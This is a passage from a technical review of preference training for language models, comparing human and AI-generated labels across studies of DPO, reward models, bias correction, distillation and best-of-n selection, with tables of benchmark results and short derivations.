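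Noise cannot explain the lead, since GPT-4's labels were much more consistent than the crowdworkers'. A model that the team trained on its pool of 13 simulated annotators, with a quarter of the labels flipped, won only 43% of comparisons, no better than SFT. The crowdworkers' labels were nearly as noisy as the pool's, with a variance of 0.35 against 0.43, but still raised the win rate by 11 points. They must have contained something the judges valued that the simulated labels lacked or obscured, perhaps better judgement or just the group's own preferences.

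### Fourteen datasets, one 13B model

Ivison and colleagues covered far more data, but their experiment was much less controlled. They took Tülu 2 13B, an open-weight model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 2, and trained it with DPO on 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback. They averaged its scores over six benchmark categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The table lists ten of the datasets.

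| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Pairs | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, average of four scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Trained annotators | 9,270 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
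| StackExchange | Votes on a website | 500,000 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Crowdworkers | 9,686 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | Volunteers | 20,465 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Volunteers | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

The best AI-labelled dataset beat the best human-labelled one by 2.9 points. Factual knowledge scores stayed within about a point of the SFT model's after preference training on any of the datasets.

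Training on Chatbot Arena's votes gave the worst averages entirely because of safety scores, which fell by almost 34 points with the 2024 set. Without the safety category, the 2023 set would average 52.2, ahead of HH-RLHF and HelpSteer at 51.1 each. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. Another possibility is that the volunteers voted against refusals. Half of the safety score depends on how well a model tells dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous, and a model that has learned never to refuse does badly on that half.

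Training on HH-RLHF and HelpSteer, which were labelled by paid workers, raised the safety score slightly, while training on Arena votes lowered it. The paid workers had instructions to follow, whereas Arena's visitors voted for whichever response they preferred. Because human-feedback datasets can have opposite effects on safety, a comparison with AI feedback depends heavily on which one the researcher picks.

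### What else differs between the datasets

UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF differ in many ways, including their instructions, the models that wrote the answers and how labellers expressed a preference. The two AlpacaFarm sets allow a much fairer comparison because their instructions and answers come from the same project. The AlpacaFarm average was only 0.7 points higher with GPT-4's labels (56.9) than with human labels (56.2), and the GPT-4 set has twice as many pairs.

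Changing other aspects of the dataset while keeping the same type of labeller has a much larger effect. GPT-4 labelled both UltraFeedback and the AlpacaFarm set, but their averages differ by 4.1 points. Averages for the human-labelled sets span 6.6 points, from Chatbot Arena to HH-RLHF.

The two AlpacaFarm sets also ranked in the opposite order from the one crowdworkers had found on LLaMA 7B. The results are compatible, because Ivison and colleagues used a different starting model, DPO instead of PPO, and benchmarks instead of crowdworkers. Tülu 2 was also stronger than the model that wrote AlpacaFarm's answers, so it may have had little to learn from either set.

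Some of the other differences can be checked one at a time:

| What changes | Result |
|---|---|
| Size: HH-RLHF cut from 158,530 pairs to 60,908 | 58.1 falls to 57.8 |
| Size: UltraFeedback cut from 60,908 pairs to 10,000 | 61.0 falls to between 57.3 and 58.1 |
| Scoring: UltraFeedback's overall score replaced by the average of four | 60.3 rises to 61.0 |
| Answers: 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs from strong, middling or weak models | 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 |

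UltraFeedback beats HH-RLHF by 3.2 points when both have 60,908 pairs, so size does not explain that lead. Size may explain all of its lead over HelpSteer, because sets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs score about the same as HelpSteer does with 9,270. Each of these sets draws its answers from only a third of the models, which may lower its score a little, but the result still weakens the case that GPT-4's labels are better per pair than those of NVIDIA's annotators. The practical advantage of AI labels here is that a developer can afford six times as many.

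The strength of the models that wrote the answers made little difference. Ivison and colleagues conclude that which answer is labeled as preferred matters more than how good the answers are.

The benchmarks may also favour UltraFeedback. Its lead over HH-RLHF totals 17.7 points across the six categories, and 7.4 of them come from instruction following. Two of the three tests in that category are versions of AlpacaEval, whose judge belongs to the same GPT-4 family as UltraFeedback's labeller. However, another 4.9 points come from reasoning, where software can check the answers, so a favourable judge doesn't explain the whole lead.

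*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a way to compare open DPO datasets pair by pair. An open-weight Llama model with 70 billion parameters tags each pair with the type of task, the difficulty of the request and how well the request is written. Researchers could use these tags to match human-labelled pairs with AI-labelled pairs on similar requests. The method also uses a reward model to check whether the preferred answer is the better one. This check is less suitable for comparing labellers, because when a person and the reward model disagree, the person may be right.

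### Weaker labellers

GPT-4 was much stronger than the models that researchers trained on its labels, and PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than PaLM 2 Extra-Small. A developer whose own model is among the best has no stronger model to use as a labeller. Other developers may want a small labeller because it is cheap and runs on their own hardware.

Lee and colleagues also used PaLM 2 Extra-Small to label the summaries. It agreed with people much less often than the large labeller did, but people still preferred the model trained on its labels to the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained on the large labeller's labels (p = 0.07 for the difference).

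Direct scoring, in which the labeller rates each answer during training, worked better still. With the small model as scorer, the trained model beat SFT on 74% of summaries and 66% of helpful replies, about the same as human labels had achieved through a reward model. People preferred its summaries to those of the model trained on the same small labeller's pairwise labels 60% of the time, or 56% at equal length. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because no information is lost in training a separate reward model and the scores don't become outdated as the policy changes.

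On the helpfulness task, the scorer and the starting policy were the same model, so the model improved by learning from its own ratings. This fits Lambert's argument that judging an answer is easier than writing one. The experiment covered only one round of training, so it doesn't show that the process can continue indefinitely.

A labeller's agreement with people did not reliably predict how well the trained model would do. In another summarization test, PaLM 2 Large labelled summaries using two different prompts, which agreed with people 76.1% and 78.0% of the time. People preferred the model trained with the second prompt 59% of the time (55% at equal length), so a gain of under 2 points in agreement seemed to matter a good deal. But the model trained with the first prompt beat SFT only 63% of the time, less often than the model trained with the small labeller, which had only 62.7% agreement.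 This comparison is limited because the figures come from separate evaluations, and results varied between them: the model trained with the second prompt beat SFT 71% of the time in the main evaluation and 67% in this one.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used much smaller labellers, with 125 million or 500 million parameters. They trained these labellers on 30% of a dataset's human labels and had them label the other 70%. They then trained a larger open-weight model on that 70%, using either the human labels or the small labeller's.

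They also weighted each pair by the labeller's confidence. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the labeller's scores for the two answers, the weight is

$$c = 2\sigma(\Delta) - 1.$$

A difference of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10 and a difference of 2 gives 0.76, so the larger model learns mostly from pairs that are easy for the labeller. The table also includes an older method by Tao and Li (2025), which trains the small labeller differently and uses no weights. Each figure in the table is the share of the trained model's answers that a reward model scored above the SFT model's, averaged over four model sizes.

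| Data and model family | Human labels | Tao and Li's method | Confidence-weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue, OPT | 59.9% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| Anthropic dialogue, Qwen 2.5 | 67.3% | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| Reddit summaries, OPT | 55.2% | 50.0% | 58.2% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen 2.5 | 58.1% | 58.7% | 63.4% |

Training on a tiny model's labels worked better than training on human labels, but the model may not be the better labeller, because only its labels had confidence weights. The experiment therefore changed both the source of the labels and how much each pair counted in training. Giving the human labels the same weights would separate the two effects, but the main comparisons don't include that test. The weights may reduce the influence of close or confusing pairs, which could help with human labels too.

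The results for Tao and Li's method are even harder to take at face value. On the dialogue data, labellers trained with it matched human choices only 52.1% and 52.6% of the time, barely above chance. Yet models trained on their labels scored slightly higher than those trained on human labels. Labels this close to chance can contain very little information about what people prefer, so much of the measured gain probably came from something else, such as a general style that the reward model scores highly.

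No people judged these models, and each result comes from a single training run. For the dialogue data, the judge was a reward model from Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 project that used both people and AI to select its preference data. The paper also reports results on UltraFeedback, but the original labels it counts as human came from GPT-4.

The method needs human labels to train the small labeller, but it could reduce the number required. With 30% of the human labels for the dialogue data, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 75.2%, compared with 72.7% for ordinary DPO on all of them. An OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters scored lower with the method (69.9%) than with ordinary DPO (71.9%).

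### Mixing human and AI labels

Developers can combine human and AI labels, most simply by putting them all into one training set. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summarization this way. The resulting policy beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone, and people showed no clear preference between the two policies. The team still thought other combinations were promising, such as training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved model's answers, or using far more AI labels than human ones.

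Cui and colleagues reported a large gain from mixing, but for a reward model and not a chat model. Their reward model, UltraRM, predicted human choices correctly 66.8% of the time when they trained it only on UltraFeedback. Adding three datasets of human preferences raised this to 71.0%. The breakdown by test makes the gain look less general:

| Test set | UltraFeedback only | With human data | Human training data from the same source? |
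|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 66.7% | 71.0% | Yes |
| OpenAI, summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% | Yes |
| Stanford, Reddit votes | 68.4% | 73.7% | Yes |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.1% | 65.2% | No |

Accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points where the added human data matched the test and by 0.1 points where it did not. The reward model apparently learned more about what those particular groups of people liked than about how to recognise a good answer in general. Cui and colleagues read the WebGPT result as evidence that UltraFeedback transfers well to new data, which is also reasonable. For developers, human labels help most when they come from the people and tasks the model will serve.

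A better reward model doesn't guarantee a better chat model. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on a mixture of about 260,000 pairs, including UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and HelpSteer. It scored 79.8 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 61.0 for a version trained only on UltraFeedback. But after PPO with the mixed reward model, the chat model averaged 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 with the UltraFeedback version. With 70-billion-parameter reward models, the averages were 61.8 for the mixture and 62.8 for UltraFeedback alone.

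### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Pooling the labels also misses the chance to use human labels to measure the AI labeller's errors. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a small human-labelled set to estimate the AI labeller's bias and then subtracts it.

Suppose an AI labeller picks the longer answer in 60% of 10,000 pairs. In a further 500 pairs labelled by both people and the AI, the AI picks the longer answer 62% of the time and people pick it 52% of the time. The AI's bias is about 10 points, and subtracting it from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 50% for the large set. Pooling all 10,500 labels, with the human label for each of the 500 pairs, would give 59.6%, because there are too few human labels to change the average much.

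The method applies the same subtraction to the training loss. Let $\ell(z)$ be the DPO loss for a pair with the label $z$, and let $\hat z$ be the AI label and $z$ the human one. With $N$ AI-labelled pairs and $n$ human-labelled pairs, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI pairs}} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human pairs}} w_i\big[\ell(\hat z_i) - \ell(z_i)\big].$$

The AI labeller also has to label the human pairs, so that the second sum can compare the two labels. When they agree, the bracket is zero and the pair has no effect. When they disagree, the bracket simplifies. Let $m$ be the policy's score $s$ for the AI labeller's choice minus its score for the person's choice. Then

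$$\ell(\hat z) - \ell(z) = -\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m) = -m,$$

and subtracting it adds $w\,m/n$ to the loss. Training therefore pushes $m$ down, which moves the policy towards the person's choice on exactly those pairs where the AI labeller went wrong.

The weight $w$ is needed when different models wrote the answers in the two sets. A pair counts for more if the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers would have been likely to write it too. Xia and colleagues estimate the weights with a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart. If the same model wrote both sets, every weight is 1.

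They also derive an upper limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. The part that depends on human labels grows with $\nu/n$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the AI labeller disagrees with people and $n$ is the number of human labels. Halving the disagreement therefore reduces this part as much as doubling the number of human labels. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the human labels are the standard to aim for, so the method would reproduce any bias that people have.

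In the experiments, the team deliberately gave the AI labellers strong biases, so they agreed with the reliable labels only 63% to 67% of the time. Reliable labels made up 20% of the data. The team used ordinary DPO on the mixed labels as the baseline, and DPO with reliable labels for all the data to measure the room for improvement.

| Task | Added bias | Mixed labels | Corrected | All reliable |
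|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Towards the first answer | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Reddit summaries | Towards longer answers | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Towards text the labeller finds likely | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The figures are win rates against the SFT model for reviews and against the datasets' answers for the other tasks. The correction closed about half of the gap to fully reliable labels on reviews and about a third on dialogue. A related method that doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model gave less consistent results.

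In these experiments, a sentiment model supplied the reliable labels for the reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the other tasks, so none came from people. The same models also judged the results. With GPT-6 Luna as an independent judge, the gain from the correction was 2.2 points on summaries and 1.6 on dialogue, where each win rate has a margin of error of 1.9 points. The experiments show that the method can undo a known, artificial bias, but it is still unclear whether it works as well on the subtler differences between people and an ordinary AI labeller.

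A developer with a few thousand human labels may do better using them alone, because an AI labeller that disagrees with people too often can add more noise than information. In the earlier example, an estimate from the 500 human labels alone has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The corrected estimate, which adds AI labels, has a standard error of about 2.0 points if the AI labeller disagrees with people on 20% of pairs, but about 2.7 points if it disagrees on 35%. The balance may differ when training a policy, because training is more complicated than estimating one percentage and AI labels can cover many more instructions. But the labellers in these experiments disagreed with the reliable labels on 33% to 37% of pairs, and the main results don't include a model trained only on the reliable 20%.

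## Experiments that compare AI feedback with imitation of a stronger model

A developer who can use GPT-4 to label preference pairs can also have it answer the same instructions and train a model on those answers. Comparing a model before and after AI feedback can't show which method is better, because the improvement may come simply from access to a stronger model. A fair test uses the same strong model and instructions for both methods.

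### The same model as teacher and labeller

In 2024, Sharma and colleagues compared AI feedback with imitation of a stronger model. They took about 46,000 single-turn instructions from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-3.5 had written the answers. They had GPT-4 and an early version of Claude answer the same instructions, which gave them three possible teachers. GPT-4 and Claude also served as labellers.

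For AI feedback, the team fine-tuned a base model on a teacher's answers to 10% of the instructions, then used DPO on labelled pairs for the other 90%. Using so little data for SFT did little harm, since Llama 7B barely improved when its SFT data grew from 10% to 100% of the instructions. For imitation, the team used SFT on all the instructions. The base models came from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. The team evaluated the resulting models on the first version of AlpacaEval, with the labeller as judge.

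Each preference pair contained one answer from the SFT model and one from the teacher, whereas developers normally take both from the SFT model. The team used mixed pairs because it found that they produced better models, and it wanted to test AI feedback under favourable conditions.

After SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, training on preference labels from GPT-4 or Claude raised the win rate by more than 10 points for most base models. The exception was Llama 7B, which gained much less from GPT-4's labels. But SFT on the labeller's own answers, without any preference labels, did as well or better for every base model. Adding the labeller's preference labels after this SFT brought little or no further gain.

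Sharma and colleagues concluded that AI feedback helps when the model giving the feedback is stronger than the model that wrote the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) answers. Many open projects had used GPT-3.5 for the SFT answers and GPT-4 for the feedback, so part of the apparent benefit of feedback came from making up for weak SFT data.

The final version of the paper adds a smaller experiment with PPO on Mistral 7B. The best run gained 3.4 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, compared with 14.4 for DPO, and still scored well below SFT on GPT-4's answers. The team had limited computing power for PPO and thinks this may explain the weak result.

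### What a weak student can't discover

Sharma and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked by true reward. The student's answers cluster around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. One policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's answers, while the other learns from 500,000 pairs of the student's answers, labelled by true reward. Feedback improves the student, but it still does much worse than the policy that imitates the teacher, because the student's pairs contain hardly any very good answers to reinforce.

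A simplified calculation shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the student's answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of $s$, and the reward rises by $k$ with each step up the ranking. Multiplying this curve by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the formula for the best policy, gives a bell curve of the same width with a mean of

$$40 + \frac{s^2 k}{\beta}.$$

With $s = 5$, $k = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the mean moves only from 40 to 45. Moving it to 80 would require $\beta = 0.0125$. The policy would then depend on how the reward model scores answers eight standard deviations above the student's average, and the student almost never writes such answers.

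*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that DPO training gives no direct signal to raise the probability of a good answer that is missing from the data. However, the proof treats each answer separately, while in a real network, training on one answer also changes the probabilities of others. A model may therefore still generalise to better answers than it has seen.

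The explanation from the toy problem fits only part of the main experiment. It fits when GPT-3.5 was the teacher, because none of the pairs contained a GPT-4 answer. But when GPT-4 was both teacher and labeller, every pair contained a GPT-4 answer, and feedback still added little.

Pan and colleagues suggest a reason for that too. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution that the preferred answers come from and $\pi_l$ the distribution of the rejected ones. If the two are sampled independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

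$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the rejected answers come from the SFT model, then $\pi_l = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and with $\beta = 1$ the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so DPO just imitates the preferred answers. GPT-4 probably preferred its own answers to the student's most of the time, so the student learned much the same thing from feedback as from SFT.

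The match isn't exact, because Sharma and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05, which makes the exponent 20. An answer that is 10% more likely from the teacher than from the student would have its weight multiplied by $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7. In theory, DPO with a small $\beta$ exaggerates the differences between teacher and student, which can help if the differences are improvements but do harm if they are quirks of style.

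### Swapping the preference pairs

Llama 7B's small gain could mean that its own answers made poor training pairs, or that the model was bad at learning from pairs. To find out, Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B on pairs made with Mistral 7B's answers, and the other way round. These are the win rates:

| Model in training | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
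| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the pairs changed each model's score by 2.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The two models' scores differed by more than 20 points whichever pairs they used. The base model therefore mattered far more than which model had supplied the answers, and a result from one base model does not reliably predict the result from another.

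The swap was probably only partial, though. If the team built these pairs in its usual way, half the answers in both sets came from GPT-3.5. The table also gives final scores rather than gains, so much of the gap may have existed before DPO.

### A similar test on a model that already follows instructions

Sharma and colleagues used one chat benchmark, single-turn instructions and models from 2024 or earlier, and nearly all their evidence comes from DPO. They argue that using the same model as labeller and judge should have favoured AI feedback. However, preference leakage is stronger for imitated answers than for labels, so it may have helped SFT instead.

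*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison but reports a very different result. The researchers used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as either teacher or labeller for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with instructions from real chatbot conversations. For feedback, the smaller model wrote both answers in each pair. The larger model rated them with a single overall score, on UltraFeedback's four qualities, or against a checklist written for that instruction. Small programs helped score checklist items that code could verify.

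| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.3 | 36.2 | 78.1 |
| SFT on the larger model's answers | 32.6 | 33.3 | 73.5 |
| DPO, overall score | 51.0 | 33.4 | 76.1 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback's four qualities | 52.8 | 38.7 | 80.0 |
| DPO, checklist | 54.6 | 37.1 | 84.1 |

InFoBench tests whether a model meets all the requirements in a request. Imitation scored lowest on every benchmark in the table, though on AlpacaEval its result was almost the same as that of feedback from an overall score.

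The most likely reason for the difference from the 2024 result is that the experiments started from different kinds of model. Sharma and colleagues trained base models, which had almost everything to learn about following instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through Alibaba's post-training, and a plain round of SFT may have undone some of it. Training on feedback about the model's own answers changes the model less.

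Whether the labels helped also depended on the grading method. A single overall score lowered two of the three results and left the other about the same, while a checklist from the same labeller raised all three. Grading the pairs for 130,000 instructions with checklists took about four days on eight H100 chips, while training took about three hours. This supports Sharma and colleagues' point that labelling with a model isn't necessarily cheaper than having it write answers.

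### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference training on pairs of weak answers can improve a stronger model. They hypothesize that the model learns a direction for improvement from the difference between the two answers, so it can keep improving beyond the quality of the better one.

Their simplest experiment used the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The formula from Pan and colleagues predicts this exaggeration, which is a danger because it can push a feature well past the useful amount.

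The larger experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an intermediate version of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute had created preference pairs with much larger models and paid roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o to label them. Geng and colleagues kept the instructions but took every preferred answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a labeller.

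| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Original pairs, labelled by GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| 3B answers preferred to 1.5B answers | 63.4 |
| The same small-model answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |

GPT-4o's labels matched the rule "the bigger model's answer is better" on 80.5% of the small-model pairs and brought no extra gain on average, so a strong labeller was unnecessary here. The gains also can't have come from copying a stronger model, because the 3B model performed about as well as the SFT model overall.

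Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher match the ideal classifier, with 1 for a perfect match. Let $n$ measure how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. With enough dimensions and suitable training settings, the student very probably improves if

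$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 n > 0.$$

A student can learn from two teachers weaker than itself, but the error must be much smaller when the student is strong. With teachers at 0.6 and 0.4 and a student at 0.9, the first term is $0.2 \times 0.19 = 0.038$, so $n$ must be below about 0.042. For a student at 0.5, $n$ can be as high as 0.3. The theorem covers logistic regression, so it is only a source of intuition about language models.

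Answer quality still mattered in Geng and colleagues' experiments. Using preferred answers from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than the student, brought a gain of only 2.1 points. Once the preferred answers reached the student's own level, improving them further made little difference. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that better preferred answers kept improving the result even when the quality gap within each pair stayed the same. Both groups agree that a preference pair can contain more than a label, but they disagree about what makes it useful.

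Geng and colleagues also report that DPO with the 3B model's answers beat SFT on answers from a 72B model, which looks like the reverse of the 2024 result. But they point out that the student had already learned from answers by people and GPT-4o, so it had less to gain from more SFT.

### When the model learns style instead of quality

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found a serious weakness in pairs that always come from the same two models. Suppose a share $p_c$ of the preferred model's answers have some feature, such as headings, and a share $p_r$ of the other model's answers do. Someone who looks only at that feature can guess which answer is preferred with an accuracy of

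$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the shares are 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%, even if headings have nothing to do with quality. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help. With answers from many models, the same feature appears on both sides more often, so the shortcut becomes less useful.

In one set of experiments, training on preference data from many models, labelled by an AI, raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Using more models without a labeller recovered part of the difference for most of the models trained, so some of the improvement usually credited to AI labels may come from the variety of answers.

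Geng and colleagues had found the opposite with the larger OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which gained 5.0 points from a single pair of models and 4.8 from the original labelled data. The two studies used different student sizes, different benchmarks and mostly different pairs of models, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

The same weakness may have affected the 2024 experiment, where each pair contained one response from the teacher and one from the student. The reward model for PPO predicted GPT-4's choices with 84% accuracy, but some of that accuracy could have come from recognising GPT-3.5's style. If so, the reward model would have been a poor guide for PPO, and the comparison understated what AI feedback can do.

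### Preference training after strong SFT

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute, tests whether preference training still helps after SFT on strong answers. The team trained its reasoning models with SFT on more than two million examples, many of them with reasoning written by the open-weight models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and then with DPO.

| Benchmark | 7B, SFT | 7B, DPO | 32B, SFT | 32B, DPO |
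|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 43.9 | 50.6 | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |

The gains in chat, mathematics and programming are too large to be noise, although the models became slightly worse at following precise instructions. The team also found that more SFT on reasoning from Qwen3 32B made its model worse, while pairing that reasoning with worse examples improved it. Preference training can therefore still help when the SFT data is good, although the 2024 experiment might have suggested otherwise. But the result is stronger evidence for contrasting answers in general than for AI labels in particular.

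### On-policy distillation

In SFT on a teacher's answers, the student learns only to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. One odd word can create a context that did not appear in training, where another mistake is more likely.

On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answer and the teacher assess every token. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the score for a token $y_t$ as

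$$\log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi$ is the student and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the score is about 0.7 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the score is about −2.3. An answer of 500 tokens gets 500 scores, whereas a preference pair gets a single label.

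The method is closely related to reinforcement learning, a connection that *An RL View of OPD* (2026) develops. Over whole answers, training minimises the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, and

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The right-hand side is the usual objective of reward minus a penalty for drift from the SFT model. Here $\beta = 1$, and the reward is for answers to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the SFT model does. The objective is highest when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the teacher also limits how good the student can become. Preference labels do not impose this limit in principle, because a labeller may recognise a better answer than it would write.

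Lambert lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with forms of distillation like this. These methods require the teacher's token probabilities, and often a teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the student. They therefore suit a company with a large model of its own or a developer using two open-weight models from one family. If the strong model is available only through a service that returns text, the developer still has to choose between training on its answers and using its labels.

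### Why human feedback is different

Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that SFT on human answers could replace human preference labels. People find it easier to judge answers than to write them, and the people a developer hires may lack the knowledge or incentive to write detailed answers.

In the toy problem's terms, a person might write answers around the 50th percentile but recognise one at the 80th when the model produces it, so their labels contain information that their own answers lack. GPT-4's answers were already far better than the student's, so by imitating them the student learned most of what it could have learned from GPT-4's labels.

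Unlike when InstructGPT was developed, few developers would now rely on people to write most of their SFT data. Lambert writes that model-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones for SFT, but that the case is less clear for preference data. A developer can use a strong model's answers for SFT and then collect human labels on the trained model's own answers. The 2024 experiment did not test that combination. It found that AI labels added little after strong SFT, but it does not show how much human labels would add.

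## Reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection: theory and experiments

Sharma and colleagues relied mainly on DPO, but a developer can also fit a reward model to the labels and use it for reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection. The choice of method affects the comparison between human and AI labels, because label errors matter more when a method optimises harder.

### Why the ideal policy has an exponential form

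The best policy for the KL-penalised objective multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by an exponential of the score, and the proof is short. Take a single instruction and leave $x$ out of the notation. Let $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so that the proposed solution is $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z.$$

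Putting this into the objective cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

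Suppose the SFT model writes two answers equally often, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 1. Leaving the model unchanged gives an average score of 0.70. The ideal policy raises the average score to 0.93, and subtracting its penalty of 0.11 leaves 0.82.

### The mathematics of best-of-n

In best-of-n selection, the number of answers plays the role of $\beta$. Assume that no two answers have the same score and that the judge ranks answers exactly as the reward model does. Draw $n$ answers for the selector and one more as its opponent. All $n+1$ come from the same model, so each is equally likely to be the best of them. The selector therefore wins with probability

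$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The KL divergence also has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ answers lies below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence between the two distributions is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln u\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

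The results are in nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.

| n | Win rate over a single answer | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 1,024 | 99.9% | 5.93 |

The first 15 extra answers add 44 points to the win rate, and the next 1,008 add fewer than 6.

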